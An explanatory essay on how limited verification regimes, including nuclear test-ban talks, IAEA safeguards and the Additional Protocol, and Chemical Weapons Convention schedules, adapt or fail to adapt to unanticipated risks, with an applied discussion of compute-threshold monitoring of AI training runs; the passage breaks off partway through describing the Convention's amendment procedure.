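# Whether limited monitoring regimes can adapt to risks nobody anticipated

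## What a limited monitoring regime is and how it can fall behind

A monitoring regime is an arrangement that lets an outsider check whether a state or a company is keeping to a rule. For example, nuclear inspectors measure uranium, bank examiners read loan books, and privacy regulators demand records from technology firms. The outsider is called the verifier, a term that covers inspectors, supervisors, auditors and automated checking devices. The verifier's scope is the set of questions it may ask and the places, data and methods it may use to answer them. In a limited regime, the parties settle the scope as a closed list before monitoring begins.

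The people who write such a list have in mind what could go wrong and who would cause it, which security engineers call a threat model. Diplomats who wanted to ban nuclear tests in the 1950s worried that a superpower would explode a bomb in secret, so they argued about seismographs. Many people now drafting limits on artificial intelligence worry about very large training runs, so they argue about computer chips. A list that suits its threat model can work for decades, but the parties can also keep finding no violations while a danger the list's designers never considered develops elsewhere. The way the limits are written strongly affects whether the parties can then add the missing question, how long that takes and who can refuse.

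### Five ways to limit a verifier

The most familiar limit on a monitoring regime is the subject it covers. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty did not cover missiles of the same range on ships or aircraft. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) places the treaty in the longer history of nuclear inspection.

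Other regimes limit where inspectors can go. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has still not entered into force, would let inspectors visit the site of a suspected explosion. The treaty text, published by the CTBTO (2023), the organisation preparing to police the ban, limits the inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and to 50 kilometres in any direction. It also limits the team to 40 people, except during drilling, and excludes citizens of the state that requested the inspection.

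Negotiators can also limit the methods used for monitoring. The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) lets states fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The aircraft may carry four kinds of sensor, and the cameras may not pick out detail finer than 30 centimetres. A commission must approve any new kind of sensor by consensus, so a single state can block it.

A limit on permitted use lets the collector gather data but restricts what anyone may do with it. The Census Bureau's *Title 13* reproduces the American law that bars officials from using census answers for anything except statistics. The census does not monitor compliance, but arms-control negotiators use the same kind of limit. States may use Open Skies photographs only for the purposes of that treaty.

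The tightest limit is on the form of the answer inspectors get. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) built prototype detectors to check whether a sealed container held the radioactive material its owner had declared. Each detector shows a green or red light and then deletes its measurements, so an inspector who thought of a better question the next day would have no data to answer it with.

### Why parties insist on limits

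A government that resists inspection is often hiding something other than a violation. Between the world wars, British officials opposed arms inspections because they would have revealed shortages. In 1932 the Admiralty warned the cabinet that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was tolerable only while other countries did not know. American officials of the period feared that inspections would reveal the defences of the Philippines to Japan. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) collects these cases and argues that such fears explain much of the failure to control arms.

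Companies have a commercial version of the same worry. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers what a monitor might need to see to confirm that an AI training run stayed below an agreed size: chip inventories, network traffic, perhaps the workload itself. A rival could use this information to learn where a laboratory's bottlenecks are and how it organises its most valuable process. The laboratory must also consider what better software might extract from the stored records in ten years. A party in this position can sign only an agreement with a closed list of what the monitor may see.

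Coe and Vaynman put the argument in a model with two states. One could arm in secret and the other wants to prevent it. In each period the first state can invest in a weapon at cost *k*, and the investment succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitoring state detects the attempt with probability τ. Cheating therefore comes to light with probability λ + τ(1 − λ), either because the weapon appears or because the monitor catches the failed attempt. The state will keep its promise if

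δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

Here *S* is the value both sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward. *W* is what the cheating state could extract once armed, *V* is what it would get after being caught, and δ discounts the future. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, and the larger it is, the higher τ has to be. This sets a minimum for how much the verifier must see.

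There is also a ceiling on how much inspection a deal can allow. Inspectors checking that weapons are absent also learn other things, such as the layout of a base or the weakness of an army, that improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war. Past some level of openness, that state would do better to attack or build more arms than to keep the bargain. A deal is possible only where the floor lies below the ceiling. In the model, if inspection revealed nothing of military value, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

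Coe and Vaynman hold technology fixed, but the inequality also implies that a regime can become inadequate as technology changes. A quicker or more powerful route to a weapon increases the temptation to cheat, which raises the floor, so a scope that once gave enough assurance no longer does. The parties can open up further only if there is room under the ceiling. If there is none, a better procedure for amending the treaty will not help them.

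The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s succeeded because spies could see a battleship under construction, whereas limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors and failed. Iraq, which had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, obstructed later inspections mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the service that guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. In the INF talks, American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept such inspections at home. They settled for continuous monitoring of one factory, with a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Limiting what the sensor revealed made this more intrusive monitoring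 acceptable.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on who is judging it. Soviet leaders changed their minds about inspections between 1985 and 1987 largely because they came to suspect their own generals of protecting incompetence. If leaders' perceptions set the ceiling on monitoring, the theory is hard to test, because the clearest sign that they thought the ceiling too low is that they refused a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must want some agreement before the design of monitoring matters. Vaynman has since given politics more weight. According to the New Books Network's summary, her *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty about an adversary's domestic politics can make agreements possible.

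### The number of inspections in 1963

American, British and Soviet negotiators began talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests in October 1958. That summer, an international conference of scientists had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, so American officials wanted the right to visit the sites of unidentified tremors. Their standard figure was 20 visits a year, because they wanted to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about a hundred such tremors a year.

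Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, usually offered three inspections. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, he regarded anything more as tantamount to spying. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* reports that Moscow withdrew the offer in November 1961. Moscow renewed it in December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had proposed two to four inspections in a private conversation, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. No interpreter had been present. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) backed Dean's version, noted that the United States had come down from between 12 and 20, and offered any reasonable precaution against spying by inspectors travelling to a site. He added that he did not fully understand why the matter gave the Soviet side such difficulty.

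One reason Moscow kept inspectors out, according to Khrushchev's memoirs, was that they would have found that "we were in a relatively weak position." The Admiralty had expressed the same fear thirty years earlier.

By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspection visits a year, and Kennedy would have considered six or even five. The Soviet Union stayed at two or three. Daley points out that both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government should tolerate, not seismic measurements. The arithmetic supports him. If a hundred doubtful tremors a year was still the right count, seven random visits would have reached seven per cent of them and three visits three per cent. Inspectors would have improved the odds under either quota by picking the most suspicious events, but some tests could still have been missed. Both sides were bargaining over how far the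 chance of a visit would deter a test.

In Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections, according to a telegram from the American envoy Averell Harriman quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that he compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room and leave the bacon. The negotiators turned at once to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could monitor with its own instruments from outside the other's territory. They initialled the treaty ten days later. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections.

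The gap of four inspections a year was not the only obstacle to a complete ban. The two sides had not settled how inspections would work, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing, and Harriman thought that Khrushchev chiefly wanted a treaty to isolate China. Still, the talks show how a dispute about verification can change the rule itself. Because the parties could not agree on how to check underground tests, they left them legal. The United States was preparing larger underground explosions by August 1963, and underground testing continued for three more decades. The treaty did cut radioactive fallout sharply, which Kimball and Boese argue removed much of the public pressure for a wider ban. The complete ban, with its limit of 1,000 square kilometres on the area of an inspection, came 33 years later.

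### Comparing regimes by intensity

In April 2026, Wan, Miars and colleagues at Uppsala University tried to measure the strength of verification in arms control agreements. *Trust but Quantify* scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 based on six variables: the number of monitoring mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors, whether inspections start automatically, the provision for states' own satellites and sensors, and how many stages of a weapon's life the monitoring covers. START I, the 1991 American–Soviet treaty on long-range weapons, scored 58.69, and its successor New START scored 56.84. Open Skies scored 36.47. The Biological Weapons Convention, whose members never agreed on a verification protocol, scored 18.82.

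The work came out of a two-day research sprint. The researchers chose the weights themselves, giving the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and their online tool lets users change the weights to see how the ranking changes. The scores are therefore not meaningful to two decimal places, though the gap between START I and the Biological Weapons Convention is probably real. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored an average of 13.97 points higher than the rest. Both groups had outliers, which the researchers concluded were better explained by the politics of the negotiation than by the danger of the weapon. Washington and Moscow, for example, could each demand as much access as they gave.

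A high score does not indicate whether a regime can take on a new question. The INF Treaty scored 53.74, among the highest in the set, but it did not cover missiles launched from ships.

### Three ways to miss a danger

When a regime misses something, people usually call for stronger monitoring, but that can mean fixing any of several problems. The verifier may have had no right to check. It may have had the right but not used it; under Open Skies, each state has a yearly quota of flights over other members but no duty to fly them. Or the verifier may have checked, found something worrying and reported it to people who did nothing or could not agree on what to do. Something like this last case happened with the INF Treaty. Each side accused the other of violations, the joint commission could not resolve the accusations, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

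Widening a regime's scope helps only if it lacked the right to look. An agency that never used its old powers may leave new ones unused too, and neither wider powers nor fuller use of them will move a government that has the evidence and prefers to wait. In practice, these problems can be hard to tell apart. Under a quota of three inspections a year, the verifier could not have inspected a fourth suspicious tremor, even though the treaty allowed inspections of that kind. An inspector saving the last visit for something worse would have looked to outsiders much like one who did not want to inspect.

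Suppose two states sign an agreement on AI because both fear a model that could help someone design a weapon. When they sign, only enormous training runs, the long computations that produce models, yield one that capable. They therefore agree that an inspector may ask each laboratory one question a month: did any training run exceed 10²⁶ operations? Operations are the individual calculations that chips perform, and engineers use them to measure the size of a run. The inspector may check the chip logs only to answer that question.

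One laboratory trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is under the limit of 10²⁶. A year later its engineers train the finished model further on a small collection of specialised problems. This uses 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the limit, and afterwards the model can do what the two states feared. The inspector asks the monthly question, and the laboratory truthfully answers no. Adding the two runs together would not change the answer, since the total is 6.1 × 10²⁵.

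The monitoring failed because the inspector had no right to ask what the model could do. The inspector asked everything the agreement allowed, on time, and got an honest reply that gave no one a reason to act. If the agreement had also entitled the inspector to see the laboratory's safety tests, and the inspector had never requested them, the failure would have been neglect. If the tests had arrived and the two governments had not acted on them, it would have been a failure to respond.

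The example exaggerates a real weakness that Daley describes. Better training methods increase the ability that a given amount of computing produces, so a run that complies with the rule can produce the result the rule was meant to prevent. Letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers can also add abilities without new training. He still defends counting operations as a near-term measure, because a large run needs enough chips and power for outsiders to notice.

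Lowering the limit to just under 10²⁴ would have caught this AI model, but also many harmless projects, and the next method might need even less computing. Checking abilities directly would require an inspector who can test the AI model or read the laboratory's own results, which brings back the ceiling in Coe and Vaynman's model. The state whose laboratory is ahead would give away the most under such inspections, and it could block them because an amendment needs both states' signatures.

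## Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Al Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and checked the uranium that Iraq had reported. In other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors could not enter on a routine visit, Iraqi scientists were separating plutonium and testing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. Like the inspector of AI laboratories in the example above, the IAEA inspectors could ask only the questions on their list, although Iraq, unlike the laboratory, was lying. In the six years after the war, the agency's members widened the list, partly by reading the old agreement more broadly and partly by writing a new one. They still disagree about how much the old agreement allows.

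### The agreement of 1972

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept inspections covering all its peaceful nuclear material. A committee open to all IAEA members drafted a standard agreement for these inspections in under a year, and the agency published it as INFCIRC/153. The official text dates from June 1972. Each state signs its own version with the agency, so there are many two-party treaties with almost identical wording.

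*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) describes a system much like an audit, in which a state reported its nuclear material and inspectors checked the reports against what they could count and measure. The inspectors aimed to notice in time if anyone diverted a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a bomb. On routine visits they could go only to "strategic points", places inside a declared plant that the state and the agency had chosen in advance as sufficient for checking the accounts.

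Full accounting began only when uranium was pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so a state did not have to say how much ore it processed at home. It did not have to report imports of specialised equipment, or factories that made parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, because neither involved nuclear material. It also did not have to tell the agency about a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there.

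The agreement also let the agency request a special inspection, which could include places the state had never declared, if it thought its information was inadequate. If the Board of Governors, the 35 states that direct the agency, judged the matter urgent, the state had to comply or face a report to the UN Security Council. In two decades the agency carried out one special inspection, in Romania, where a new government had asked it to investigate what the previous regime had done.

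Delegations from Euratom, the western European nuclear community, did much to confine routine inspections to strategic points, according to David Fischer's official history of the IAEA, which the lawyer Dan Joyner quotes in Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood*. Some governments feared that inspectors would engage in industrial espionage, according to *IAEA Safeguards Additional Protocol*, a paper that Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, published around 2008. AI companies have the same worry about outsiders who might study their training runs.

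The negotiators also assumed that few states could afford to build a second, secret set of nuclear plants, and that other countries would easily notice one. A cheating state would therefore have to divert material from plants the agency already watched. Rosenthal and colleagues suspect the negotiators also assumed, without saying so, that intelligence services would find any secret plant and tell the agency where it was. In the year before the Gulf War, several governments were intercepting Iraq's purchases for a centrifuge programme, but none gave the agency a location. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that a narrow system made sense in 1970, when it had to be affordable. The case for it weakened as enrichment and plutonium separation became cheaper.

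### What inspectors found in Iraq

After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights in Iraq than they had under the 1972 safeguards agreement. Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at Tuwaitha. Elsewhere on the site, inspectors found that staff had separated plutonium, converted uranium into forms suitable for enrichment, run electromagnetic enrichment machines and worked on a neutron initiator, which starts a bomb's chain reaction.

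The larger plants stood far from Tuwaitha, and Iraq had exploited almost every gap in the accounts to supply them. At Al Qaim it produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate, which was not pure enough to be subject to accounting, and fed it to an undeclared conversion plant. It bought centrifuge parts and high-voltage power supplies abroad, and the exporting countries had no duty to tell the agency. Three large sites, including a second electromagnetic enrichment plant and a centrifuge plant, were well advanced but had not yet received nuclear material, so Iraq had no firm obligation to report them. The first evidence that Iraq had enriched uranium came from microscopic particles on the clothes of hostages it had held.

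In Iraq, the main problem was that the agency lacked the right to look. Its unused power of special inspection complicates that judgement, since on paper it could have asked to go anywhere. But to use the power, it needed a reason to suspect a particular place, and it had no right to the mining reports, export records and factory lists that might have supplied one. At least one government suspected the enrichment plant at Tarmiya before the war. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have followed up such a tip a year earlier without much stronger evidence.

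The agency made matters worse by rarely using its right to recheck the designs of working plants and by not systematically reading published sources for signs of secret work. Doing more of both might have raised questions about Tuwaitha, but it would not have led inspectors to Al Qaim.

### Completeness, and North Korea's refusal

Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, began with changes that needed no new treaty. In November 1991 his staff asked the Board to confirm the agency's right to special inspections, including at undeclared places. The Board did so in February 1992, but added that it expected such inspections only "on rare occasions". Germany and Belgium were annoyed that the Board left out a passage about using intelligence supplied by governments.

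The Board also closed the 180-day loophole that month by calling on states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. The deadline was in the subsidiary arrangements, technical papers that each state negotiates separately with the agency, so the Board could ask states to change those without amending the main agreement. Agreeing on the change took about three months.

These decisions rested on a distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one. A declaration is correct if everything in it is where the state says it is, and complete if the state has left nothing out. In September 1991 the agency's members had already asked Blix to check that South Africa's first declaration was complete. South Africa let inspectors go wherever they asked, and in 1993 it disclosed that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons.

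In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but the agency's analysis of samples from the plant pointed to several operations. American satellite images showed two structures nearby that looked like disguised stores for radioactive waste that could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea called them military sites and refused entry. Blix requested a special inspection, and in February 1993 the Board demanded one within three months. North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the treaty, so the Board reported it to the Security Council.

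The Council could not make North Korea comply. American negotiators later reached a deal that froze the plants under IAEA supervision, but without the inspection Blix had asked for. The agency had used its existing powers well, with help from new laboratory methods and another country's satellites, and had reported what it found. The response to its report failed. DFAT's paper notes that, as of about 2008, the agency had not sought another special inspection of a suspected undeclared activity, and suggests that the longer the power went unused, the more exceptional it seemed.

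### Programme 93+2

By 1993 the agency's staff thought that better use of old powers would not be enough. That year they started Programme 93+2, a review due to finish two years later. Its outside advisers wanted environmental sampling, wider use of published information and something modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections. Several governments were wary. Germany's representative worried that the agency would look like an "international police force", and India's feared that inspectors would become "police on the prowl".

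In March 1995 the Board discussed whether it could authorise all the proposed measures by issuing its own interpretation of the 1972 agreement. The agency's staff advised caution because the safeguards agreements were treaties with individual states. The agency could not be their sole interpreter, and it should not claim more authority than they clearly implied. Voluntary co-operation would not be enough either, since a state could withdraw it.

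Blix's staff therefore divided the proposals in two. Part 1 measures rested, in their view, on existing authority, and Part 2 measures needed each state's new consent. Rosenthal and colleagues reproduce the agency's legal table from 1996, and the main items were these:

| | Part 1: existing authority | Part 2: new consent |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Closed plants and past activities; research that uses nuclear material; early designs of new plants | Research without nuclear material; mines and unrefined uranium; factories making specified equipment; trade in that equipment; future plans |
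| Access | Unannounced routine inspections at strategic points | Places on a nuclear site beyond the strategic points; mines, factories and laboratories in the wider declaration |
| Environmental samples | Places that inspectors could already enter | The newly accessible places, and other locations on request |
| Working methods | Unattended cameras and remote transmission of data | Simpler approval of inspectors |

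In June 1995 the Board took note of the plan to start on Part 1, the measures that needed no new consent. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996) shows that these measures still needed co-operation. Staff sent a questionnaire to 59 states and two regional systems and had 25 replies by the end of July 1996. They had also begun collecting reference samples at enrichment plants and at hot cells, the shielded rooms where technicians handle radioactive material.

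Part 2 had to be negotiated. A committee open to IAEA members met in July 1996 to work on a draft treaty and finished in April 1997, and the Board approved the text on 15 May. The committee's members narrowed the draft, partly to limit the burden on their industries. In earlier talks Brazil had pointed out that one of its installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private firms, most of which also did other work, and that no country would let inspectors into all of them. The final text left out "dual-use" goods, equipment with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, although the United States had wanted them included. It also dropped an early proposal for systematic checks on where exported equipment went.

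The negotiation might easily have failed, but Iraq had just been defeated and could not obstruct it, and North Korea kept attention on the danger. The five nuclear-weapon states also agreed to accept at least some of the new measures, which partly answered the complaint that only other countries would bear them. According to research that Rosenthal and colleagues cite, Germany resisted until President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl. The agency still took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to agree on a text, and each state then had to decide whether to sign it.

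### What the Additional Protocol added

The result was the Model Additional Protocol, a second treaty that a state can add to its 1972 agreement. A state that adopts it must declare its mines, its plans for the next ten years, the factories that make items such as centrifuge parts, and its research on enrichment and other parts of the fuel cycle, even where no nuclear material is present. It must also report exports of specialised nuclear equipment.

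Inspectors gain access to any part of a nuclear site, on two hours' notice or less if they are already there for an inspection. Elsewhere they must normally give 24 hours' notice. They may visit a place that the state has not declared only to resolve a question or an inconsistency, and they must begin by taking environmental samples, such as swabs from surfaces that may hold traces of uranium. They may use radiation detectors and other agreed methods only if the samples don't resolve the matter. The agency may not sample across whole regions until it has shown that the technique works.

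The Protocol would have opened the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha to inspectors and required Iraq to report its uranium production at Al Qaim. It would have done less about a site such as Tarmiya, because a government that hides a plant will not declare it. DFAT's paper acknowledges that stronger access rights are unlikely to help if the agency has no information about a location. Against a state determined to cheat, the Protocol is useful mostly because it increases the number of records that must agree with one another. A state hiding a centrifuge plant would have to keep it out of both its own reports and its suppliers' export reports.

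By 30 June 2025 the Protocol was in force in 144 states, 138 of which also had comprehensive agreements of the 1972 kind, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Another 47 states had a safeguards agreement but no Protocol. Where both treaties are in force, the agency can conclude that a state has declared all its nuclear material and diverted none, a finding it calls the "broader conclusion". The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) counts 75 states with that conclusion and 63 still under evaluation.

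The broader conclusion also brings a state fewer routine visits. For example, Laura Rockwood, who spent 28 years at the IAEA and handled the legal side of the Protocol's negotiation, writes in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the agency can inspect an ordinary power reactor once a year instead of four times if it is satisfied that the country has no secret plutonium separation. This gives states a reason to accept wider questions.

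A smaller reform shows how slowly the agency can change many separate treaties. States with very little nuclear material may sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspections. The original version also exempted them from submitting a first report on all their nuclear material. In 2005 the Board decided that the exemption was too generous and offered a stricter text. Twenty years later, 86 states had the new version in force and 13 still had the old one. The agency says it can no longer reach any conclusion about those 13.

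### A quick way to amend that nobody has used

The Protocol's drafters foresaw that their lists would become outdated. Annex I names 15 activities that a state must declare, mostly the manufacture of nuclear equipment, and Annex II lists the equipment whose export it must report. In 1996, some states wanted every party to approve each change to the annexes, but others thought this would be too slow. Belgium came up with the compromise now in Article 16.b, which lets the Board change either list on the advice of an expert group that any IAEA member may join.

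This simplified change alters a list without amending the main text. A new entry would take effect four months after the Board adopted it, without ratification by any parliament. Mayhew (2023) notes that it would automatically apply to every state with a Protocol.

Mayhew (2022) found in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* that no one had invoked the procedure in 25 years. Goodman and Stern (2023) reported in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* that no state had yet made a formal proposal.

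The lists had meanwhile fallen behind. The drafters copied Annex II from the mid-1990s version of an export-control list kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries. The group has revised its list 13 times since 1993. Mayhew identifies several omissions, including tritium, a form of hydrogen used in advanced weapons. The drafters left it out even though an IAEA official had told them that the existence of tritium alone indicated nuclear material somewhere. Mayhew also considers newer equipment for separating plutonium and systems in which a particle accelerator drives a reactor.

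The length of the procedure cannot explain the delay. Between 2005 and 2007 a committee of the Board met six times to consider ways of strengthening safeguards, including updating the annexes, but could not agree on any recommendations. Mayhew reports that participants largely saw the committee as a political body. Governments that wanted a stronger Protocol also had reason to hold back, because many states had yet to sign the existing one and a longer list might have put them off. The suppliers had an easier task because they were revising guidelines for their own exports, among a smaller group of countries with similar interests.

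Members had already argued over automatic updating in 1993, when the Board set up a voluntary scheme for reporting exports. The United States proposed that changes to the suppliers' list carry over to the scheme's list unless a government objected within six months. Developing countries, which did not belong to the suppliers' group, insisted that the Board approve each change. The Board updated the scheme's list in 1994 and 1996 but has not done so since.

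Goodman and Stern point out that such lists are unusual in nuclear safeguards. The 1972 agreement covers all nuclear material, so the agency does not need permission to follow the material into a new type of reactor. In 2025 its staff were already preparing to inspect floating reactors and reactors fuelled with molten salt. That broad definition has lasted better than the Protocol's precise lists, although it does not cover workshops that handle no nuclear material.

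### Iran and the withdrawal of consent

IAEA membership alone does not oblige a state to accept safeguards. Rockwood (2013) explains in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* that the agency needs each state's consent, usually given through an agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges members without nuclear weapons to sign the 1972 agreement, but the Board has never made the Protocol compulsory.

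Iran applied the Protocol provisionally, without formally bringing it into force. This gave inspectors the wider scope at once, but Iran could end the arrangement by its own decision. It had suspended the arrangement by the time DFAT published its paper. It later resumed applying the Protocol, and in 2021 it stopped again, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website. The 2021 halt ended the agency's rights under the Protocol to declarations from Iran's centrifuge workshops and to short-notice visits away from declared nuclear material.

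Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the dispute has since spread to the older 1972 agreement. In its June 2026 statement, the EU complained that the agency could not verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had previously declared, and could not reach a conclusion for 2025 about material at several plants. The European governments blame Iran's lack of co-operation and insist that Iran cannot suspend the 1972 agreement under any circumstances. Their legal position is stronger on this agreement than on the Protocol, but in June 2026 inspectors still did not have the access they were due under the agreement.

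### Whether the old agreement already covered secret plants

Iran's position gives urgency to the old legal issue of whether the agency may search for undeclared material in a state that has only the 1972 agreement. Saying yes relies on reinterpretation, which means asking a new question under an old text.

Rockwood argues that the agency has always had this authority. Paragraph 2 of the agreement gives it the "right and the obligation" to ensure safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use, whether or not the state has reported it. In 1970 the drafters rejected a proposal to limit inspections to material the state had reported. Rockwood also cites the Board's decisions on South Africa, Romania and North Korea, all made before the Protocol was drafted. In her view, the Protocol gave inspectors better tools for a duty they already had.

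Joyner calls this revisionist. Under paragraph 2, safeguards apply "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement", and apart from special inspections, which he regards as the one proper route to undeclared material, those terms set out detailed procedures only for checking what a state has declared. He argues that the Board cannot settle the matter because it is not entitled to interpret a treaty between the agency and a single state. He also quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's former head, who recalled that for decades the agency was expected only to verify what states had declared.

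Rockwood and Joyner both accept that a special inspection can reach an undeclared site. They disagree about the steps before it, such as collecting information to look for suspicious signs, and about whether the agency may refuse to clear a state until its suspicions are settled. Rockwood is more convincing on the drafting history, since it is hard to see why negotiators would reject a limit they meant to impose. Joyner is more convincing on practice, because the agency behaved for twenty years as though the limit existed, and in 1995 its own staff warned against reading too much into the text.

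Rockwood distinguishes between a duty and the means of carrying it out, and she does not claim that inspectors may enter any building under the 1972 agreement. Joyner overlooks this distinction when he also claims that her reading would give the agency unlimited access and leave the Protocol with no purpose. Rockwood's practical worry is that if states adopt the narrow reading, a country without the Protocol could block inquiries into a secret programme, returning the agency to its position before 1991.

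### The quarrel over the "State-level concept"

The same dispute arose again over how the agency plans its inspections. Before 1991 it judged each plant separately. After Iraq it gradually introduced what it came to call the State-level concept, in which analysts consider a country's nuclear activities together, use all the relevant information they have, and design a set of inspections for that country. The agency introduced this as a Part 1 measure, and therefore under its existing powers.

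Nobody seriously challenged the system until 2012, when Russia did. This surprised Rockwood, who notes that Russia had supported the earlier reforms. Other states shared some of Russia's concerns. They feared that the agency's staff would make political judgements about countries, and they asked what counted as relevant information and why the staff could introduce the system without the Board's approval. Rockwood admits that the staff had explained themselves poorly. The objections were reasonable because these states had accepted inspection on fixed terms, and a plan tailored to each country leaves more to the inspector's discretion than a plan tied to each type of plant.

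The agency produced an 11-page explanation in 2013 and a longer supplement in 2014. The Board took note of the first report, neither approving nor rejecting it. The work continued, and the IAEA (2019) reported that by the end of 2018 it had plans for 130 states, which held 97 per cent of the material it inspected in states with comprehensive agreements.

Its staff have since tried to leave less room for personal judgement. They now estimate how long a state would need to complete each possible route to a bomb's worth of material, and group the routes into those that would take two years or less, two to five years, and five years or more. Shorter routes and more dangerous materials get more attention. To keep the estimates consistent, they use standard processing times for a model secret plant, which experts from the European Commission and thirteen states, including Russia, helped to define.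 By June 2025 they had applied the new method to 45 states, and the expected number of visits had stayed the same or fallen for almost all of them.

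## Chemical weapons inspection and the nerve agents missing from the list

Nobody has tried the Additional Protocol's quick procedure for updating its lists, but members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have used a similar one. In November 2019 they added several groups of nerve agents to the list of chemicals that inspectors follow most closely. This was the first change to any of the Convention's lists since it took effect in April 1997. Someone had used one of the added agents the year before to poison a former Russian spy in an English city.

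### A general ban and three lists

The Convention, which has 193 members, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its catch-all definition of a weapon depends on purpose, so it covers substances that nobody has named. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections from The Hague, publishes the definition. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and its type and quantity must fit the permitted purpose. A waterworks may store tonnes of chlorine, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if a helicopter crew drops it on a town, as happened in Syria.

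A laboratory test can identify a substance but not what its owner intends to do with it, so routine monitoring is based on three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or ingredients for them. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses on a large scale. States declare the sites that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts, and inspectors visit those sites. According to a note at the head of the schedules, reprinted in OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

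A new nerve agent can therefore be illegal but uninspected. Inspectors also check some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, according to *Fundamental Provisions* from India's authority for the Convention (NACWC). But those checks are meant for commercial production and would miss a laboratory making a few grams of an unlisted poison.

The Soviet Union developed several families of nerve agents of this kind during the Cold War, now known as Novichoks, from the Russian for "newcomer". In *Updating the CWC* (2020), the chemist Stefano Costanzi and the biodefence specialist Gregory Koblentz write that Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but chose not to try to add them to the schedules. The governments feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of weapon to anyone who wanted one.

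Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, later described the agents in a book. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011 but found nothing they could verify. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), a study by a former OPCW official, reports that this was still the case in 2018. Published accounts disagreed even about what the agents were.

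### How members can change a list

The Convention has two procedures for changing its text, both in Article XV. A full amendment needs a special conference, which meets only if a third of the members (65 of 193) ask for it within 30 days of receiving the proposal. At least 97 members must then vote in favour and none against. Every state that voted in favour must also ratify the change, so a delay in one of them can hold it up for years. The amendment binds all members, including any that abstained, 30 days after the last of these states ratifies it.

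Paragraphs 4 and 5 provide a simplified change for technical and administrative details in the annexes, and for any change to the schedules. It works as follows:

1. A member sends its proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who passes it to all the others.
2. Within 60 days, the Director-General assesses what the change would mean for the Convention.
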